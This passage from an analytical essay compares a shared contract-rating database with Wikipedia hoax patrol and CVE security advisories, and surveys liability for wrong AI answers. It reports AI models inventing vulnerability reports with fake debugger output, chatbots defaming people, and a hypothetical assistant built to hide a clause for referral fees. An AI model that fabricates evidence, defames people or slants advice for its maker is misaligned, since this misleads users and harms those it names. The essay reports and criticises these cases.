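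Editors flagged 90% of the hoaxes within an hour of patrol, 92% within a day, 94% within a week and 96% within a month. One in a hundred lasted more than a year. A hoax that survived its first day had a 50% chance of lasting at least another month and an 18% chance of lasting another year. Most hoaxes had few readers, but 24 received more than 10,000 views each. One, about an imaginary war called the Bicholim conflict, held Wikipedia's "good article" status for about five years.

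These figures include only hoaxes that somebody caught, so the true survival rate must be higher. They also exclude false facts inside otherwise accurate articles, which more closely resemble a false point in an otherwise accurate review.

People are bad at recognising a hoax by reading it. Kumar and colleagues showed participants a hoax next to a real article and asked them to identify the hoax without searching the web. They were right 66% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A machine-learning program was right 86% of the time. People tended to trust articles that looked well formatted, while the program also considered the author's previous edits and how often other articles mentioned the subject. Language models can now easily produce the right formatting, so signals outside the text have become more important.

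A database of verdicts could use similar signals. For example, ToS;DR could ask for a second review when several new accounts submit only good points about one company, or when a few recent points change a grade.

### Groups that work together

Vandals usually act alone, but businesses and political groups can organise. In 2015, Wikipedia's volunteers blocked 381 accounts that they believed one coordinated group had used for secret paid editing. They also deleted 210 articles the accounts had created, mostly promotional pieces about businesses and artists, according to the Wikimedia Foundation, the nonprofit that runs Wikipedia (quoted in Price, 2015, *Wikipedia Blocks 381 User Accounts For Dishonest Editing*). The case became known as Orangemoody, after the first account the investigators found.

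The group looked for businesses whose draft articles Wikipedia had rejected. Some members posed as administrators and demanded money to publish the articles and protect them. A similar group could tell the small photo lab that it would get a bad grade unless it paid. Two false blockers might be enough to produce that grade, and a business with 400 customers may not know how to challenge them. Operators of a shared database therefore have to protect companies from extortion by contributors, as well as prevent companies from manipulating the verdicts.

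Fake accounts are more dangerous when the people in charge control them. From at least 2011 until 2020, a small group of administrators controlled the Croatian edition of Wikipedia and introduced far-right bias and disinformation. They blocked people who disagreed and used a network of fake accounts to make their policies look popular (*Recent research*, The Signpost, 2024). *Croatian Wikipedia* (Smallbones, 2021) reports that a discussion among Wikipedia editors led to a global ban on the group's leader, Kubura, in November 2020. The Wikimedia Foundation published an outside expert's report on the affair in 2021.

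Croatian Wikipedia had the usual tools for finding and reversing bad edits. They didn't help because the group making the bad edits was also the one that could block accounts and settle disputes. The public edit history allowed outsiders to document what had happened, but it took about a decade for outsiders to remove the group's leader.

The Serbian edition was similar in size and age and faced similar threats, but no such group took it over. *Governance Capture in a Self-Governing Community* (2023) investigated why, using interviews with 15 people from the two editions and the wider Wikipedia movement. In their summary, the Community Data Science Collective's *A new paper on the risk of nationalist governance capture*, the researchers say one of the three factors they identified was whether a project seemed valuable enough to capture. They also emphasise the design of a project's institutions.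 The study compared only two editions, so it can suggest causes but can't show how much each one mattered.

The Wikimedia Foundation intervened sooner in the Chinese edition. In 2021, it banned seven users and removed twelve administrators' powers after investigating an alleged infiltration. Global Voices' *Behind Chinese Wikipedia user ban* (2021) describes a dispute between users in mainland China and Hong Kong that involved threats and canvassing in elections.

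ToS;DR is much smaller than Wikipedia and has no equivalent of the Wikimedia Foundation above it. But its open licence would let anyone copy the data and start a rival project if someone captured the original. People who had installed the ToS;DR extension would still receive the captured project's grades until they switched.

### What carries over to verdicts on contracts

Wikipedia's quick repairs depend on people who watch for changes, and few people would watch a page about a minor company's terms. Suppose one user in a thousand checks the points behind a grade and reports the grade if it is false. If a million people look up Larkfile each year, someone would report a false grade after about nine hours on average. If 400 people a year look up the photo lab, its false grade would last about two and a half years on average.

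In this simple model, each false grade misleads about 1,000 people before anyone reports it, so low traffic makes up for the long delay. Kumar and colleagues tested a similar idea on hoaxes and found instead that the ones that lasted longest also had more views in total. A false grade for an obscure service could therefore do more harm than its low traffic suggests.

A wrong grade is also harder to spot than vandalism, because a false B looks exactly like a real one. Someone who sees only the letter in a browser extension has no reason to investigate. The Wikipedia hoaxes that survived patrol, many of which lasted for months, are therefore a better guide to how quickly anyone would correct a grade than the 42% of incidents that editors repaired within one view.

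Checking a disputed verdict should be easier than investigating a hoax, though. A reader may need to search books to find out whether a war happened, but can compare a ToS;DR point with its quotation in a minute or two, unless the complaint is that a point is missing.

Attackers can also exploit the time that checking takes. An attacker could create about 5,000 points, as many as were in ToS;DR's backlog in May 2026, for about $10 if writing each one cost as much as having Claude Haiku 5.5 read Larkfile's documents once. The attack would work if it kept curators too busy to approve an accurate warning about the training clause, even if they approved none of the attacker's points. ToS;DR could limit the number of unreviewed points from each new account, but the attacker could open more accounts, as Moore and Clayton warned about PhishTank.

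## What shared security advisories show

Software engineers shared verdicts long before volunteers began grading contracts. A security advisory is a published record of a software flaw, the versions it affects and its severity. Someone investigates the flaw once, and everyone who uses the software can act on the result.

### From a flaw to a warning

Suppose a researcher finds a flaw in PixOpen, a fictional code library that many photo programs use to open image files. It takes four steps to turn the discovery into a warning for a particular user:

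1. **The flaw gets a number.** The Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) programme, founded in 1999, gives each publicly disclosed flaw a unique number, so that everyone can tell they are discussing the same one. According to NIST, the US standards agency, a nonprofit called MITRE maintains the programme and the US cybersecurity agency, CISA, sponsors it. In 2025, 453 organisations could assign numbers, according to Hartman, in *Statement from Matt Hartman on the CVE Program*. Many of them are software makers.
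2. **Analysts add details.** NIST's National Vulnerability Database (NVD) copies each new record within about an hour. Analysts then add a severity score, the type of flaw, references and a list of affected products that software can read. This work is known as enrichment.
3. **Other databases publish it for developers' tools.** The GitHub Advisory Database and Google's OSV identify software by the package names developers use, and give the range of affected versions. Anyone can propose a correction to a GitHub record, and GitHub's staff review it much as ToS;DR's curators review points. OSV collects records from GitHub and other databases, so corrections usually go to the database a record came from.
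4. **A scanner looks for a match.** It lists the components in a program and compares them with the records. If the flaw affects PixOpen from version 2.0 up to 2.5, and Larkfile's desktop app contains version 2.3, the scanner raises a warning.

Matching is easier for software than for contracts because developers number their releases, and a flaw in version 2.3 will still be in version 2.3 in ten years. Larkfile can replace its terms without numbering them, so a program has to compare hashes. An advisory also covers a range of versions, because someone has worked out which change introduced the flaw and which one fixed it.

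### One flaw, two scores

The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) rates flaws from 0 to 10. Its most useful feature for contracts is that it separates a base score, which is the same for everyone, from an environmental score, which users work out for their own systems. In version 3.1, the base score of a flaw whose effects stay within the flawed program is

score = 6.42 × [1 − (1 − C)(1 − I)(1 − A)] + 8.22 × V × D × P × U

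C, I and A measure the harm to confidentiality (secrets leak), integrity (someone alters data) and availability (the system stops working). The other values measure how easy an attack is: the route an attacker can take (V), the difficulty (D), the access rights the attacker needs first (P) and whether a user must act (U). The standard rounds the result up to one decimal place and caps it at 10. Version 4.0 replaced the formula with a lookup method but kept the two kinds of score.

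Suppose an attacker can use the PixOpen flaw to take over a computer by sending it a picture over the internet, with no password and no help from the user. The base score would then be 9.8, and scores of 9.0 or higher count as critical.

The wedding photographer runs PixOpen on a studio computer that shows a slideshow of published pictures. The computer has no network connection, and restarting it restores everything from a read-only disk. To get an environmental score, the photographer changes the answers that differ for this computer. CVSS also lets users halve the weight of a harm that matters little to them, or raise it by half if it matters a lot.

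| | Base score | Slideshow computer |
|---|---|---|
| Route of attack (V) | Over the internet: 0.85 | Only by touching the computer: 0.2 |
| Confidentiality (C) | High harm: 0.56 | None, since the pictures are public: 0 |
| Integrity (I) | High harm: 0.56 | Low harm, half weight: 0.11 |
| Availability (A) | High harm: 0.56 | Low harm, half weight: 0.11 |
| Harm part of the score | 5.87 | 1.33 |
| Ease-of-attack part | 3.89 | 0.91 |
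| Score | 9.8 (critical) | 2.3 (low) |

The other three values stay at 0.77, 0.85 and 0.85. The photographer has not disputed the shared record, and the office computer that receives clients' pictures by email would still score 9.8. Anyone who disagrees with the 2.3 can see which answers produced it.

A contract database could work the same way if it published both its ratings and the answers behind them. A shared entry on Larkfile's training clause might record that the licence covers every photo and that users cannot opt out. The parent could leave the clause's weight unchanged, while the photographer could raise it because the pictures belong to clients.

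CVSS also shows what users need to know to do this. The photographer had to know how the slideshow computer starts up and what an attacker could reach. Abdullahi (2026), in *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000*, argues that security teams need to consider whether attackers are using a flaw, how exposed their systems are and how much an attack would harm the business. Few consumers could answer the equivalent questions about a contract without help.

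A user may also have the flawed code without being at risk. Software makers can announce this in a Vulnerability Exploitability eXchange (VEX) statement, which gives a product one of four statuses for a flaw: affected, not affected, fixed or under investigation. If Larkfile's app includes PixOpen but never runs the flawed part, Larkfile can publish a "not affected" statement that gives this reason, and scanners can drop the warning.

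The equivalent for a contract would be a statement that Larkfile's arbitration clause probably does not bind consumers in the EU, with the legal reason. However, VEX statements usually come from the product's maker, which knows the code best but also has a motive to play down problems. Larkfile should therefore not announce which of its own clauses are harmless, and a consumer organisation would be a better author.

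### How reliable the records are

A flaw's base score is supposed to be the same no matter who calculates it. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of NIST’s Management of the National Vulnerability Database* (2026) tested this on a random sample of flaws. Two of a group of three specialists from the office's cybersecurity staff independently rated each flaw. Their ratings were identical for only 8 of the 69 flaws they completed (12%). The auditors also tried an AI model and found similar inconsistency.

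That figure makes the disagreement look worse than it is, because a base score depends on eight ratings and a single difference counted as a mismatch. If two people agree on each rating with probability *a*, independently of the other ratings, they agree on all eight with probability *a*⁸, which equals 12% when *a* is about 76%. This is close to the 79% agreement among Marotta-Wurgler and Stein's law students, although the questions were very different. NIST also replied that its own analysts get several months of training and that it double-checks every score.

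Lists of affected products are harder to produce than scores. Analysts spend most of their enrichment time on them, and even large software companies have struggled to write them in NIST's format. CISA stopped making them in December 2024, partly because they took so long. Tom Alrich, who leads a group working on software identifiers, said in *CISA outlines improvement plan for CVE program* (Starks, 2026) that a large and growing share of new CVE records contain no machine-readable identifier. Without one, a scanner may miss a flaw that is already public.

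There is no agreed measure of how often such records are wrong. The CVE Consumer Working Group's *CVE Data Quality Assessment Framework*, which would define one for each use of the data, is still a draft. Errors occur even in basic fields. MITRE acknowledged that 87% of its recent records had inaccurate publication times (Gooding, 2026, *MITRE Acknowledges Inaccurate Publication Timestamps in 87% of Its Recent CVE Records*). It plans to retire the old system responsible in 2027.

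### The backlog

NIST's analysts, who are contractors, generally kept up with new flaws until February 2024, when their contract lapsed and the work almost stopped. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General found that NIST had known since July 2022 that it could not renew the contract with the same firm. CISA had also paid nearly $3.8 million, about half the NVD's budget, in the 2023 financial year and did not renew the payment.

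NIST hired a new contractor in May 2024 and promised to clear the backlog by the end of September. That would have required about 6,200 records a month, but NIST has never managed more than 5,000. The backlog grew from about 13,000 records at the start of June 2024 to more than 27,000 by the end of 2025.

Delays also affected the most urgent records. CISA keeps a list of flaws that attackers are known to be using, and civilian federal agencies must fix those within two weeks. The auditors checked 226 flaws on the list and found that NIST had not enriched 34% of them within one weekday, a deadline the auditors chose themselves.

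In April 2026, NIST stopped trying to enrich every vulnerability record. It announced that it would prioritise flaws that met certain criteria and move the backlog from before March into a category called "Not Scheduled" (NIST, 2026). The criteria favour software that federal agencies use and other critical software, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NIST Drops NVD Enrichment for Pre-March 2026 Vulnerabilities* (2026). Users can email NIST to ask it to enrich a particular record. The change took old records out of the queue without enriching them, so a shorter queue no longer means that analysts have enriched more records.

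The number of new flaws has exceeded the forecasts. In May, the auditors expected more than 60,000 for the year. *CISA’s CVE program shake-up* (O'Flaherty, 2026) reported a forecast of 96,000. By 18 November, the total had passed 100,000. NIST enriched nearly 42,000 records in 2025, its highest annual total. At that rate, it could cover fewer than half of this year's flaws. *NIST Seeks Public Input on AI-Ready NVD Modernization* (Poireault, 2026) reported that in August the agency asked the public how to modernise the database for AI-powered research.

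NIST also no longer routinely calculates its own severity score for a flaw when the organisation that submitted it has supplied one. By August 2025, nearly 80% of the programme's participants were supplying scores. NIST officials had warned that submitters' scores might be biased, but gave the auditors no evidence of this. The volume of submissions led NIST to drop a second opinion, as ToS;DR did when it began automatically approving points from trusted staff members.

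Part of the delay occurred because the NVD had no field to show that another agency had done the work. CISA began publishing its own enrichment in May 2024, but NIST declined to use it until March 2025 for this reason. By the end of 2025, the two agencies had duplicated at least 21,000 pieces of work, which cost NIST about $200,000. A contract database could accept outside help without this problem if it recorded the reviewer of each verdict.

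### The funding scare

On 15 April 2025, MITRE warned that its contract to run the CVE programme would expire the next day. KrebsOnSecurity's *Funding Expires for Key Cyber Vulnerability Database* (2025) described the programme as a resource that security professionals worldwide rely on. CISA extended the contract by 11 months that same day. Hartman, a senior CISA official, later said that the problem had been contract administration, not a lack of money, and that the service was never interrupted.

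The cause made little difference to users, who had learned with a day's notice that one contract between two organisations supported the numbering system in all their tools. *CVE program funding secured, easing fears of repeat crisis* (Brumfield, 2026) reports that CISA and MITRE have since renegotiated the contract to remove the expiry date. Brumfield's sources said the programme also appeared to have a protected line in CISA's budget. In June 2026, *Planned NDAA amendment would codify CISA’s role in cyber vulnerability program* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported a plan to write CISA's role into law.

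Government sponsorship therefore protects a commons from the usual shortage of donations, but can leave it at risk if a contract isn't signed in time. Existing advisories would probably have survived a shutdown, because OSV and the GitHub Advisory Database hold their own copies of many records. The problem would have been numbering new flaws, since nobody else had an agreed way to do it.

### Disputed flaws and AI-written reports

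A CVE number does not prove that a flaw is dangerous. In 2023, someone obtained a number for a bug that the maintainers of curl, a free program for transferring data, had fixed in 2019. The bug could make curl wait the wrong length of time before retrying a download. The NVD first scored it 9.8. After the maintainers objected, NIST cut the score to 3.3, and the record is now labeled "disputed".

Language models made it much easier to send in false reports. In *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (2026), Daniel Stenberg, curl's lead developer, describes one that claimed a crash in a function that did not exist and included invented output from a debugging tool as evidence. Someone had to check these claims before rejecting the report.

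Curl tried several defences, according to LWN, a free software news site. Stenberg added a form that asked whether the reporter had used AI, but people stopped admitting it after three or four reports. Banned reporters could open new accounts. Public shaming helped a little. On 1 February 2026, curl stopped paying rewards for reports of flaws.

The false reports then almost disappeared, but the number of reports kept rising. In April, Stenberg wrote in *High-Quality Chaos* (2026) that reports were arriving at about twice the 2025 rate and that 15% to 16% described real vulnerabilities, the same share as before AI or slightly higher. Ending the rewards may have helped, but Stenberg also noticed a change in the quality of the reports, nearly all of which now involved AI. In September 2025, curl had received three or four reports a week. In one week in late October 2026, it was receiving about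 ten a day, according to Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] October 24, 2026*.

A recent batch shows what AI still gets wrong. In November 2026, a scanning service from Anthropic reported 45 vulnerabilities in curl. Stenberg (2026), in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, gave the maintainers' initial verdicts:

| Maintainers' verdict | Reports |
|---|---|
| Vulnerability, low severity | 5 |
| Ordinary bug | 36 |
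| Not a bug | 3 |
| Completely wrong | 1 |

The scanner found a real problem in 41 of the 45 cases (91%), but only 5 of the 45 (11%) were vulnerabilities. Curl had recently raised its standard for what counts as a vulnerability, which explains part of the gap. One report was completely wrong, and following its advice would have created the vulnerability it described.

The models that reviewed contract clauses also raised many false alarms. Thousands of accurate points about trivial clauses may therefore be a greater danger to a contract database than invented points, which curators could dismiss. ToS;DR's fixed ratings would help, because a contributor cannot simply call a clause alarming.

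Curl cannot ignore minor reports either. If it refuses to assign a number to a real vulnerability, the reporter can appeal and get one elsewhere. This protects the public from software makers that want to hide their flaws, but it also creates work for curl. Since 26 October, curl has asked people to submit low- and medium-severity reports in public, so that outsiders can help assess them. In *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*, Stenberg (2026) acknowledged that this would spread the work among more people without reducing the work per report.

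### How far the comparison holds

Maintainers can often test a reported software flaw. Many AI-written reports now include a reproducer, a short program that triggers the problem, so a maintainer in another country can run it and see the same crash. Similarly, a quotation lets anyone check that Larkfile's terms contain the training clause, but no program can show that the clause is unfair. The nearest equivalent is a court ruling, which may take years and apply in only one country.

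The maintainers agreed that 36 of the 45 curl reports described real bugs. Most of the argument was about whether those bugs endangered anyone. People running a contract database should expect at least as much disagreement about severity.

Advisories also have much stronger institutions behind them. The NVD's 2023 budget was about $7.6 million, an estimate based on CISA paying half, while ToS;DR depends on volunteers. US law requires NIST to research security flaws and to rate the severity of those in open-source software, though it does not mention the NVD. About 300,000 users downloaded NVD data during one month in spring 2026. Many of them are security teams that suffer when a record is wrong and have the skill to notice the error.

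Those advantages did not prevent the backlog. In April 2024, more than 50 security professionals wrote to Congress and the Secretary of Commerce to complain about NIST's silence, and the organiser said neither NIST nor the department replied. When the auditors later surveyed the signatories, 75% of those who answered said they had come to rely less on the NVD. In *VDB Woes*, the security blogger Jericho (2026) attributes the backlog to the nature of the job, because analysis takes time and there will always be more flaws to analyse. If a funded agency with expert users fell behind for these reasons, volunteers who tried to review every contract would almost certainly fall behind too.

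A contract database could start with the European Commission's 480 documents for the largest platforms, a small number compared with the more than 100,000 new software flaws so far this year. This would follow the approach NIST adopted in April, but reviewers would be more likely to finish. The photo lab's 400 customers would still need another way to get its terms reviewed.

Contract reviewers can also publish a draft verdict immediately and invite corrections. The curl project keeps serious reports private because an attacker could use the details before users install a fix, but nobody can use a warning about Larkfile's training clause to attack the parent.

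## Who answers for a wrong verdict

A wrong verdict can cost someone money. Suppose a review wrongly reports that Larkfile never trains AI on photos. The wedding photographer relies on it, uploads a couple's pictures and has to refund the couple $5,000 for breaking a promise. If a review instead falsely reports that Larkfile sells photos to advertisers, Larkfile could lose customers.

One argument for sharing is that people can hold the named publisher of a verdict to account. That could mean three different things:

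- **Tracing:** finding out how the reviewer reached the verdict
- **Correction:** getting the verdict changed
- **Compensation:** recovering money lost because of the verdict

Shared verdicts do better on tracing and correction. Neither kind of review offers much hope of compensation.

### Tracing and correcting a mistake

Anyone who disputes a ToS;DR point can trace it to a quotation and a contributor, though not always to the person who approved it.

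A chat with an assistant leaves only a transcript, which shows what the answer was but not what caused it. Asking again may not reproduce the mistake, and if the photographer asks the assistant to explain it, the explanation may also be made up.

A court has already had to consider such an explanation. Robby Starbuck, an American conservative activist, sued Google over false statements from its former chatbot Bard, including accusations of sexual assault. He also alleged that Google had deliberately biased the model against him, citing the chatbot's own output as his source. In *Starbuck v. Google LLC* (2026), Judge Meghan Adams of the Delaware Superior Court refused to dismiss the case. According to Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026), Adams called the bias theory sensational but would not reject it before the parties had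 exchanged evidence. Her ruling does not establish that a chatbot can report accurately on its own design.

A curator can correct a shared verdict with one edit, while correcting an AI system's answers can take a lawsuit. UTS (2026) describes a case that two Munich publishers brought over Google's AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries above its search results. When someone searched for the publishers with the word "scam", the summary wrongly linked them to scams. PPC Land's *Munich court holds Google liable for AI Overviews defamation* reports that a search on 10 February 2026 still produced a similar answer, although the publishers had already sent Google a formal legal warning. On 28 May, the Munich Regional Court ruled against Google. PPC Land's *A German judge just made Google responsible for what its AI says* reports that each violation of the court's order could bring a fine of up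 to €250,000. The publishers waited more than three months after their warning for this ruling, and a different false claim might require a new case.

### What a misled user can recover

Reviewers of both kinds disclaim responsibility. ToS;DR tells users of its editing site that it gives opinions without any guarantee, that nothing there is legal advice, and that its reviews don't replace reading the full terms. In its December 2024 terms, OpenAI warned users not to treat its output as a substitute for professional advice and capped its liability at $100 or what the user had paid in the previous 12 months, whichever was more. A photographer who paid $20 a month could therefore recover at most $240 of the $5,000.

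Such a cap may not bind the parent in Ireland. Under the EU's 1993 directive, a term may also be unfair if it inappropriately limits a consumer's rights when a company fails to do what it promised, though this would not help the photographer.

American courts rarely make publishers pay for wrong information, even when the publisher printed no disclaimer. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people relied on a mushroom encyclopedia, ate poisonous mushrooms and needed liver transplants. A federal appeals court held that the ideas in a book are not a product, so the strict rules on defective products did not apply. It also held that the publisher had no duty to check the book's accuracy.

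The court distinguished earlier cases in which judges had treated flight charts as products because pilots use them as technical tools, much like a compass. It suggested that software might also be a product if it fails to produce the result it was designed for. ToS;DR's written explanations resemble the mushroom book, but an assistant that answers "safe" or "unsafe" is closer to a chart, because its user may act on the answer without reading anything else. This comparison would do little for the photographer, since American product liability generally covers injuries and damaged property, not purely financial losses such as a lost refund.

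A claim for negligent misrepresentation could cover the refund. Under a widely followed American rule, a business that carelessly supplies false information to guide other people's business decisions may have to pay for their financial losses. The rule protects only the limited group the business means to guide. That favours someone who used a personal review over someone who relied on ToS;DR, because the assistant answered one photographer's question about one decision, while ToS;DR publishes for anyone who visits.

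The photographer would still have to show that it was reasonable to rely on the answer. In *Walters v. OpenAI*, a Georgia court ruled for OpenAI in May 2025 over a false statement about a radio host. Quinn Emanuel's *Defamation in the AI Era* (2026) explains that the court ruled this way partly because the user knew ChatGPT might make things up. That was a defamation case, but OpenAI could use a similar argument against a photographer who had seen its warnings.

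Companies find it harder to deny responsibility for what their own chatbots say. In 2024, a tribunal in British Columbia ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger after the airline's chatbot gave him wrong information about bereavement fares. The correct rule was on another page of the airline's website, but the tribunal did not expect the passenger to check one part of the site against another. If Larkfile's assistant misdescribed the training clause, the photographer would have a similar argument against Larkfile.

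European product law has also separated information from goods. In the *Krone* case (2021), an Austrian newspaper advised readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for two to five hours, when it should have said minutes. A reader who followed the advice suffered a toxic reaction. The EU's Court of Justice held that the wrong advice did not make the printed newspaper a defective product.

The EU's new Product Liability Directive goes further by treating software, including AI systems, as a product. It covers software placed on the market after 9 December 2026. A maker is liable for damage caused by a defect even if it took care, and it cannot disclaim that liability in its terms. But the directive does not treat information as a product, and it excludes free, open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, so it probably doesn't cover ToS;DR's grades and browser extension.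 It does cover commercial assistants, though courts have yet to decide whether a wrong answer is a defect in the software or just wrong information.

The directive covers death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, and the destruction or corruption of data. It excludes data that people use for work. The table shows how these limits apply to several losses that could follow an assistant's wrong answer about Larkfile.

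| Loss | Does the directive cover it? |
|---|---|
| The parent relies on a wrong answer about backups and loses the only copies of family photos | Possibly, as destruction of private data |
| The photographer loses clients' pictures in the same way | No, because the data were for work |
| The photographer has to refund a client | No, because the loss is purely financial |
| The parent drops a good legal claim | No, because the loss is purely financial |
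| Larkfile trains AI on pictures of the parent's children | No, because loss of privacy alone is not covered |

Most losses from a misread contract are financial, so the directive will rarely help, but it will help some claimants with tracing. If a claim is plausible, a court can order the maker to disclose evidence, and can presume the product was defective if the maker refuses.

The photographer's refund would depend on national law. The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive that would have made carelessness easier to prove, but withdrew it in 2025.

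### What a wrongly graded company can recover

Larkfile would probably sue for defamation, which generally requires a false statement of fact that harms someone's reputation. A grade is hard to attack this way because it depends on how the reviewer weighs the terms. In *Browne v. Avvo* (2007), a federal court in Seattle dismissed a claim over a website's numerical ratings of lawyers because it considered the ratings to be opinion. A point such as "This service sells your photos" is riskier for the reviewer because Larkfile can prove it false.

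In *Enigma Software v. Malwarebytes* (2023), a false-advertising dispute between two makers of security software, a US appeals court decided that calling a program "malicious" or a "threat" could be a statement of fact, while calling it "potentially unwanted" was opinion. A reviewer who quotes the clause and describes it narrowly is therefore safer than one who labels Larkfile a threat.

In the United States, Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act also protects websites by barring courts from treating them as the publisher of content that someone else provided. If a volunteer wrote the false point, Larkfile could sue the volunteer but probably not ToS;DR, even if a curator had approved the point. The protection does not cover words that ToS;DR wrote itself, which could include the standard statement in a case. EU law gives hosts less protection, since a host can lose its immunity if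 it learns that content is illegal and fails to remove it promptly. A formal complaint from Larkfile would therefore matter more in the EU.

Larkfile might not need to win a lawsuit to get an accurate point removed, because a volunteer may delete it rather than pay a lawyer to defend it. Many American states let courts dismiss a suit early if it threatens free speech and has little merit. A 2024 EU directive provides for early dismissal of clearly unfounded suits of this kind, but only in cross-border cases.

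Makers of AI systems have a weaker claim to Section 230's protection because their own software writes the text. The legal scholars Volokh and Bambauer argue in *Can AI Libel You?* that Section 230 doesn't protect AI-generated content at all. Lawsuits over such content have had mixed results so far. The table draws partly on *Defamation in the AI Age*, an overview by the law firm Haynes Boone.

| Case | Statement at issue | Result |
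|---|---|---|
| *Walters v. OpenAI* | A radio host embezzled money | OpenAI won in May 2025 |
| *Battle v. Microsoft* | A man pleaded guilty to seditious conspiracy | The court sent the case to arbitration |
| *Starbuck v. Meta* | Starbuck took part in the 2021 attack on the US Capitol | The parties settled in 2025 |
| *Starbuck v. Google* | Starbuck committed sexual assault, among other claims | The judge let the case continue in July 2026 |
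| *Wolf River Electric v. Google* | Minnesota's attorney general was suing a solar company | A federal judge returned it to state court in January 2026 |
| Two publishers v. Google (Munich) | The companies were involved in scams | Google lost in May 2026 and planned to appeal |

Wolf River's position is the closest to Larkfile's. PPC Land's *Minnesota solar company sues Google over false AI-generated claims* reports that Wolf River's sales staff noticed cancelled contracts in late 2024. According to the complaint, former customers then told the company they had pulled out after Google searches suggested it had been in legal trouble. The state had never sued the company.

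*Google Missed Key Deadline in Suit Alleging Google's AI Libeled Business* (2026), on the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy, describes Wolf River's case against Google as considerably stronger than some earlier ones. Wolf River appears not to be a public figure, so it should have less to prove about Google's state of mind, and it has evidence of lost business. One customer cancelled a $150,000 contract. Wolf River put its 2024 losses at $24.7 million and later estimated its total damages at $110 million to $210 million. No court had tested the company's figures by January, when a ruling addressed only Google's failure to meet a 30-day deadline for moving the case to federal court.

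Larkfile might never obtain this kind of evidence, because customers who act on private advice may leave without explaining why. But it can easily find a false public verdict, so the publisher of a shared verdict is more likely to be sued, even if private answers do as much damage.

Courts have also differed on whether warnings excuse an AI company. In Georgia, it helped OpenAI that the user knew ChatGPT could be wrong. In Munich, Google argued that users could follow the links and knew not to trust AI blindly. The judges rejected this, the journalist Connor reported, because the overview was a self-contained statement and gave readers no sign that it might be unreliable. The laws and products differed, so the decisions do not strictly conflict. But the German reasoning suggests that an assistant's maker might not escape liability just by linking each answer to a clause.

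A written complaint can strengthen a later claim. Starbuck alleges that Google kept publishing false statements after its executives and lawyers knew about them. The Volokh Conspiracy (2025) notes that this might show "actual malice", meaning that the company knew a statement was false or recklessly ignored that possibility. American public figures have to prove actual malice to win a defamation case.

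### When a review becomes legal advice

American states generally allow only licensed lawyers to practise law, which tends to favour shared verdicts. In 1967, New York's highest court allowed Norman Dacey to keep selling a do-it-yourself book on avoiding probate, the court process for settling a dead person's estate. The book gave general information and did not advise any particular reader. A ToS;DR point is also general, but an assistant that considers the photographer's country, client contracts and plans before recommending what to do looks much more like a lawyer.

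In 1999, a federal court in Texas ruled that the publisher of Quicken Family Lawyer, a program that helped people fill in legal forms, was practising law without a licence. Within months, Texas changed its law to allow such programs if they clearly state that they do not replace a lawyer's advice.

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has approached the issue through advertising law. DoNotPay sold subscriptions to a service it promoted as "the world's first robot lawyer". The FTC alleged that the company had never tested whether its chatbot performed as well as a human lawyer. A final order in February 2025 required DoNotPay to pay $193,000, tell past subscribers about the service's limits, and stop making such claims without evidence. The case concerned DoNotPay's advertising claims, so an assistant that gives the same advice without making those claims would not break the same rule.

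In March 2026, Nippon Life Insurance Company of America sued OpenAI in Illinois, alleging that ChatGPT had practised law without a licence by helping a woman try to reopen a claim she had already settled with the insurer. If this kind of lawsuit succeeds, Larkfile could try to sue the maker of an assistant that helped the parent challenge Larkfile's arbitration clause.

Users also lose the confidentiality they would have with a lawyer. In *United States v. Heppner* (2026), a federal judge in New York ruled that attorney-client privilege did not protect a defendant's exchanges with Anthropic's Claude. If the parent sued Larkfile, the company might be able to obtain the parent's chat about its terms.

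### Conflicts of interest and duties of loyalty

Lawyers must put their clients' interests ahead of their own. The maker of an assistant usually has no such duty, though it may profit from a misleading answer. It might earn a fee for each customer it refers to Larkfile, or it might run a rival photo service.

Pasquale and Carter (2025), in *Agentizing Privacy Preferences Without Privatizing Data Protection Policy*, expect people to use AI agents to reject privacy terms they dislike, and companies that want their data to respond by building their own agents. These agents could play down bad terms or collect data under the pretext of needing it to explain them. Companies could promote them through app stores until few people used the alternatives from consumer groups. Pasquale and Carter present this as a scenario, and their main evidence is how advertising gradually shaped search results.

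Governments could license agents whose makers prove that they have safeguards against bias, or fund agents themselves. The European Law Institute has proposed that makers disclose conflicts of interest before anyone uses an agent, although Pasquale and Carter point out that people who don't read policies and contracts may not read those disclosures either. The law could also treat agents as fiduciaries, which would oblige them to advance their users' interests.

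A duty of loyalty would cover conduct that defamation and product law largely miss. Suppose an assistant's maker earns $3 for every customer it sends to Larkfile, and therefore designs the assistant to leave out the training clause. Every sentence in the answer could be true, but the maker would still have betrayed its users. American law already treats investment advisers as fiduciaries, so there is a model to follow. Compensating people for honest mistakes would require a separate duty of care. A duty of loyalty also fits personal review better than a public database, whose readers want different things. Impartial rules and a list of sponsors are more useful for a database.

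Loyal agents also need access to the services they review. Pasquale and Carter, drawing on the legal scholar Rory Van Loo, describe how large companies have used technical barriers and legal threats against tools that help consumers. They suggest the law may need to require companies to let customers give such tools access to their accounts.

An agent that can accept contracts could do more damage than one that only explains them. Pasquale and Carter note that American laws on electronic transactions allow automated agents to form binding contracts. If the photographer's agent wrongly accepted Larkfile's training clause, the photographer might be bound by it and have to seek compensation from the agent's developer.

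Even perfectly loyal agents might not protect the public as a whole. Larkfile could offer each customer a $2 discount in exchange for training rights, and each agent might reasonably accept. The combined photos could be worth far more than the discounts. Pasquale and Carter therefore suggest that companies pay people at least 66% of their data's expected value, though they admit this value is open to dispute.

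Mark Bartholomew and Samuel Becher, who helped develop the idea of smart readers, are more concerned about the companies that already dominate online shopping. In The Regulatory Review's *Consumer Protection Law Was Not Built for Robot Shoppers*, they warn that these companies' agents may favour their owners, and that this bias may be harder to detect than a salesperson's. They propose labels, checked by outside auditors, showing which sources an agent uses and whether it favours affiliated sellers. They also want users to be able to move their preferences and history to a competing agent.

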